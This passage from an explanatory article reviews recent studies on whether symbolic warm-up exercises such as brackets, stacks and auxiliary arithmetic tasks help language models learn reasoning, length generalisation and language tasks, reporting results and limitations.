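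The savings were smaller at 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. With a warm-up of 82 million tokens, about 1% of the main data, the model needed 66% of the web text or 75% of the code. Jiang and colleagues didn't repeat the mathematics experiment at this size.

A lower loss is useful only if the model also does better at something else. Given up to 80 attempts at each problem, a small code model with the warm-up solved a few of the MBPP programming problems, while the same model without it solved none. The warm-up raised scores on two tests of science and common sense by less than one percentage point.

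### Each exercise helps some skills and hurts others

Jiang and colleagues tested what the exercises teach by training tiny models, most with two layers, each on one exercise and then on one algorithmic task. In the retrieval task, the model is given 30 pairs of symbols and must output the partner of one symbol. Reversed addition puts the units digit first, so the model can compute each carry before using it. The table gives the percentage of correct output tokens for some of the 13 exercises.

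| Warm-up | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Multiplication | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 42.7 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 39.4 | 95.5 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 46.6 | 21.3 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 43.5 | 93.5 |
| Merging lists | 9.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 63.5 | 16.9 |

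Jiang and colleagues emphasise the gains, but the losses are just as large. Nine of the 13 exercises made the model worse at sorting, and eight made it worse at reversed addition. The stack exercise cut the sorting score by 61 points. The models trained on each task after the warm-up, so the scores measure how well an exercise prepared them to learn that task, not whether they could do it without practice.

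Most of the benefit depended on the order of the symbols within an exercise: it disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the sequences in the best exercise for each task. Shuffling the trained parameters within each layer also removed most of the benefit, so the warm-up does more than set the parameters to a convenient size.

They then tested which part of the model held the benefit. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After a warm-up on copying, a model that kept all its trained parameters scored 18.8% on retrieval, while one that kept only the attention parameters, with the rest reset to random values, scored 99.0%. Copying had evidently taught the attention layers something useful and the MLPs something that interfered with retrieval. A warm-up on brackets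 of four kinds gave the opposite result, with 98.3% for the whole model and 11.6% for attention alone.

Keeping only the attention layers worked best for pure code, while keeping only the MLPs worked better for ordinary language and meant the model needed only 42% as much web text. The language result is odd because researchers generally think MLPs store facts, and the exercises contain none. Commented code and informal mathematics, which mix language with formal structure, benefited most from keeping both.

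### Why a stack works better than a queue

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) studied the stack exercise more closely in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on the exercise, then on educational web text, and finally on questions that need several dependent steps. For example, to answer where the director of a film was born, a model must first find the director and then the birthplace.

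The smaller model's score on the MuSiQue benchmark rose from 38.1 to 42.0, where 100 means every answer matched the correct wording. It gained 2.2 points on HotpotQA and 0.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The warm-up didn't improve the loss on web text, so a developer who checked only the loss would have missed these gains. The gains came from questions in which each step depends on the last. The model didn't improve consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts.

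As a control, Shinnick and colleagues kept the same input sequences but made each pop remove the oldest symbol, as in a queue. Under this rule, the sequence at the start of this section leaves t and w. Models that practised with queues did worse on the question benchmarks than models with no warm-up.

One possible reason is that a model can solve the queue task by counting. The remaining symbols are always the last ones pushed, and their number is pushes minus pops. With a stack, the model must match each pop to a particular push. Another control that kept the stack but listed the remaining symbols in random order preserved much of the benefit. This fits the idea that working out which symbols remain matters more than listing them in order.

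The warm-up helped most when it came before the web text and less when the researchers inserted it partway through. When it came after the web text, all three scores ended slightly below those of the model without it, even at the best learning rate tested. Training on Countdown solutions and on Reasoning Gym's algorithmic problems also came after pre-training, but it did carry over to other tasks. Those models learned to write out their working, whereas the stack exercise trains only the final answer.

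The advantage from an early warm-up persisted at every checkpoint until training ended, 2.69 billion tokens later. That is a long training run for a model of this size, but Olmo 3's pre-training used about 2,200 times as much text.

### Learning length from a related task

Retrieval and multi-step questions are quite different from the longer sums on which models often fail. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested length directly by training small models on a main task with short inputs and, at the same time, on related auxiliary tasks with longer ones.

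Their main task was reversed addition, in which 347 + 285 is written as 743 + 582, with the units first. In one auxiliary task, the model adds each column and ignores the carries, which gives 225. In the other, it marks each column that receives a carry, which gives 011. Adding these results column by column gives 236, which is the correct total, 632, in reverse. The auxiliary tasks therefore cover every step of addition except combining their results.

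Models that practised only addition, with up to 16 digits, failed soon after 16 digits. When models also practised the auxiliary tasks with up to 32 digits, they could add numbers of up to about 32 digits in the best runs. Practising both auxiliary tasks helped more than practising either alone, and adding without carries was the more useful of the two. Cai and colleagues found similar transfer from subtraction to addition, between ways of manipulating strings, and in both directions between two maze tasks.

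To check whether the tasks relied on the same parts of the model, they tested each of its 36 attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They replaced each head's output with its average over many examples and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. This produced a map of which heads each task relied on. The maps for the main and auxiliary tasks tended to be more alike at the points in training when the model handled longer inputs better. This pattern did not appear when the auxiliary task was unrelated.

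This is good evidence that sharing heads is correlated with transfer, but it doesn't establish which causes the other. A stronger test would prevent the tasks from sharing heads during training and see whether the transfer disappeared.

The transfer has clear limits:

- Longer inputs alone are not enough. Practice at copying the first of two long numbers did nothing for addition.
- Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the longest inputs in any of the tasks.
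- Transfer was strongest when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length. With larger gaps, Cai and colleagues suspect, a model learns to treat the difference in length as a difference between the tasks.
- Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting parameters, and accuracy on the longer sums rose and fell during training.

The models had therefore learned to add at lengths where they had practised the component parts of addition, but had not learned a rule that works at any length. This suggests that training on school problems with short numbers won't help much with long sums unless the model also practises a closely related task at greater length.

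### Deduction, induction and abduction

The studies so far used symbolic exercises at the start of training or to train small models from scratch. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned two already trained 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on worked solutions to three kinds of symbolic problem.

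In the deduction problems, the model finds truth values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. If "A or B" and "not A" must both hold, then A is false and B is true. The induction problems ask for the next number in a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The repeating pattern is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3, so the answer is 106. In the abduction problems, the model works backwards from a conclusion to the facts that would make it true.

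Cao and colleagues fine-tuned 64 models, using two teacher models, four training methods and four sets of data (one for each kind of problem, plus a mixture). They tested these models on five realistic benchmarks written in ordinary language, including detective puzzles and fact-checking. They report gains of up to 14.60 points and conclude that deduction transfers best.

The full results are much less encouraging. Only 30 of the 64 models had a higher average on the realistic benchmarks than before training. The 14.60-point gain was on a single benchmark, WinoWhy, and it came from training on abduction, which ranks last in the paper. That ranking is based mainly on the best runs. The average scores over all 16 runs for each kind of problem were 60.0 for deduction, 60.6 for induction and 60.4 for abduction, compared with 61.9 for the two models before training.

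The training method and the teacher model mattered more than the kind of reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the most reliable method added new sub-networks to the model and trained only those, which raised its average in seven of eight runs. Llama-3.3-70B was a poor teacher for the symbolic problems because it solved only 33% of the deduction problems itself and the researchers didn't remove its wrong solutions. Learning from it lowered Qwen3-8B's deduction score from 79.7% to 35.3% or less with three of the four methods. The best run, with Qwen3-30B as the teacher, raised deduction to 92.0% and induction from 67.3% to 73.0%, but left abduction almost unchanged.

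### A world without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model can extend arithmetic to a number it has never used. They trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 short sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 or 20. They then tested the models on problems such as 2 + 6 + 0 and 3 − 3.

No model learned to solve these problems without examples of zero in its training data. This included two open models with a billion parameters, which received new symbols for the digits so that they couldn't rely on arithmetic they already knew. With some examples, the models improved quickly. A model already trained on English text passed 60% with 64 examples and 90% with 1,024.

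Training on English cut the number of examples needed to learn arithmetic by 48.5% on average. Zeng and colleagues had removed almost all digits and every mathematical symbol from the English text, so the model can't have learned written arithmetic from it. A head start in arithmetic therefore doesn't have to come from mathematics. Cai and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a small model pre-trained on language and code, saved at successive points in its pre-training. The more pre-training a version had had, the longer the sums it could do after practising short ones.

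When Zeng and colleagues withheld other digits in the same way, the models did best on those in the middle of the range and struggled with nine, as they had with zero. In base 8, they did worst on zero and seven. The models may be placing an unfamiliar digit between its neighbours, which works for 5 but not at either end of the range. If so, they are interpolating without understanding what the number means. None of the models wrote out intermediate steps, and all were far smaller than the models that now prove new theorems.

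### What makes an exercise carry over

The controls with shuffled sequences, queues and copied numbers all suggest that an exercise must share specific operations with the task it is meant to help. The amount and variety of practice also matter. Jiang and colleagues found that warm-ups with only 25 to 50 different symbols carried over less well than those with 100, perhaps because a model can more easily learn particular cases when the set is small. For removing duplicates and merging lists, transfer was best when the model had learned the exercise moderately well and declined with further practice.

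Richer exercises may work better than simple ones. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) gave a 254-million-parameter model a warm-up of 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. It averaged 87.4% on 17 basic language tasks, compared with 80.3% after a warm-up on brackets and 77.3% with no warm-up. A warm-up that mixed sorting, merging and removing duplicates led to 76.8%, so its benefit had disappeared by the end of training. However, the comparison favours warm-ups in general, because it includes only tasks on which at least one model with a warm-up reached 80%.

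How these exercises compare with mathematical data is less clear, because none of these studies trains one model on procedural data and another on an equal amount of mathematics, then tests both on symbolic tasks. Procedural data can help with mathematics itself. According to *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a warm-up on grids of cells that change by fixed rules improved GSM8K scores significantly over no warm-up, though not significantly over a warm-up on brackets. But a warm-up can't replace mathematical text, which teaches notation, facts and methods that bracket exercises don't contain.

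### Larger models

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on scale in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, starting with a warm-up on symbolic exercises. The main exercise used brackets that all close eventually but may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Across three model sizes and four mixtures of training data, this warm-up raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations. The average gain was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters and 1.3 at 3 billion, so it didn't shrink as the models grew. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference.

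At 3 billion parameters, the bracket warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. The warm-up still helped at 7 billion, but Yamaguchi and colleagues had the resources to test only one exercise and one data mixture at that size. Most of their results also come from single runs.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the exercises that helped were those that improved long-range retrieval, which they measured by having the model repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that nested brackets greatly improved retrieval in tiny models. Earlier researchers had suggested that brackets prepare a model for the nested structure of grammar, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent link between better grammar and better benchmark scores.

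They also tested whether mathematics in the main training data makes the warm-up unnecessary. Increasing the amount of mathematics 13-fold left the gain from the warm-up unchanged, while removing web text nearly eliminated it. Mathematical data therefore doesn't seem to teach whatever these models learn from brackets. But the ten benchmarks cover reading, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. No one has yet tested whether a warm-up would help a 7-billion-parameter model add long numbers or follow an unfamiliar algorithm.
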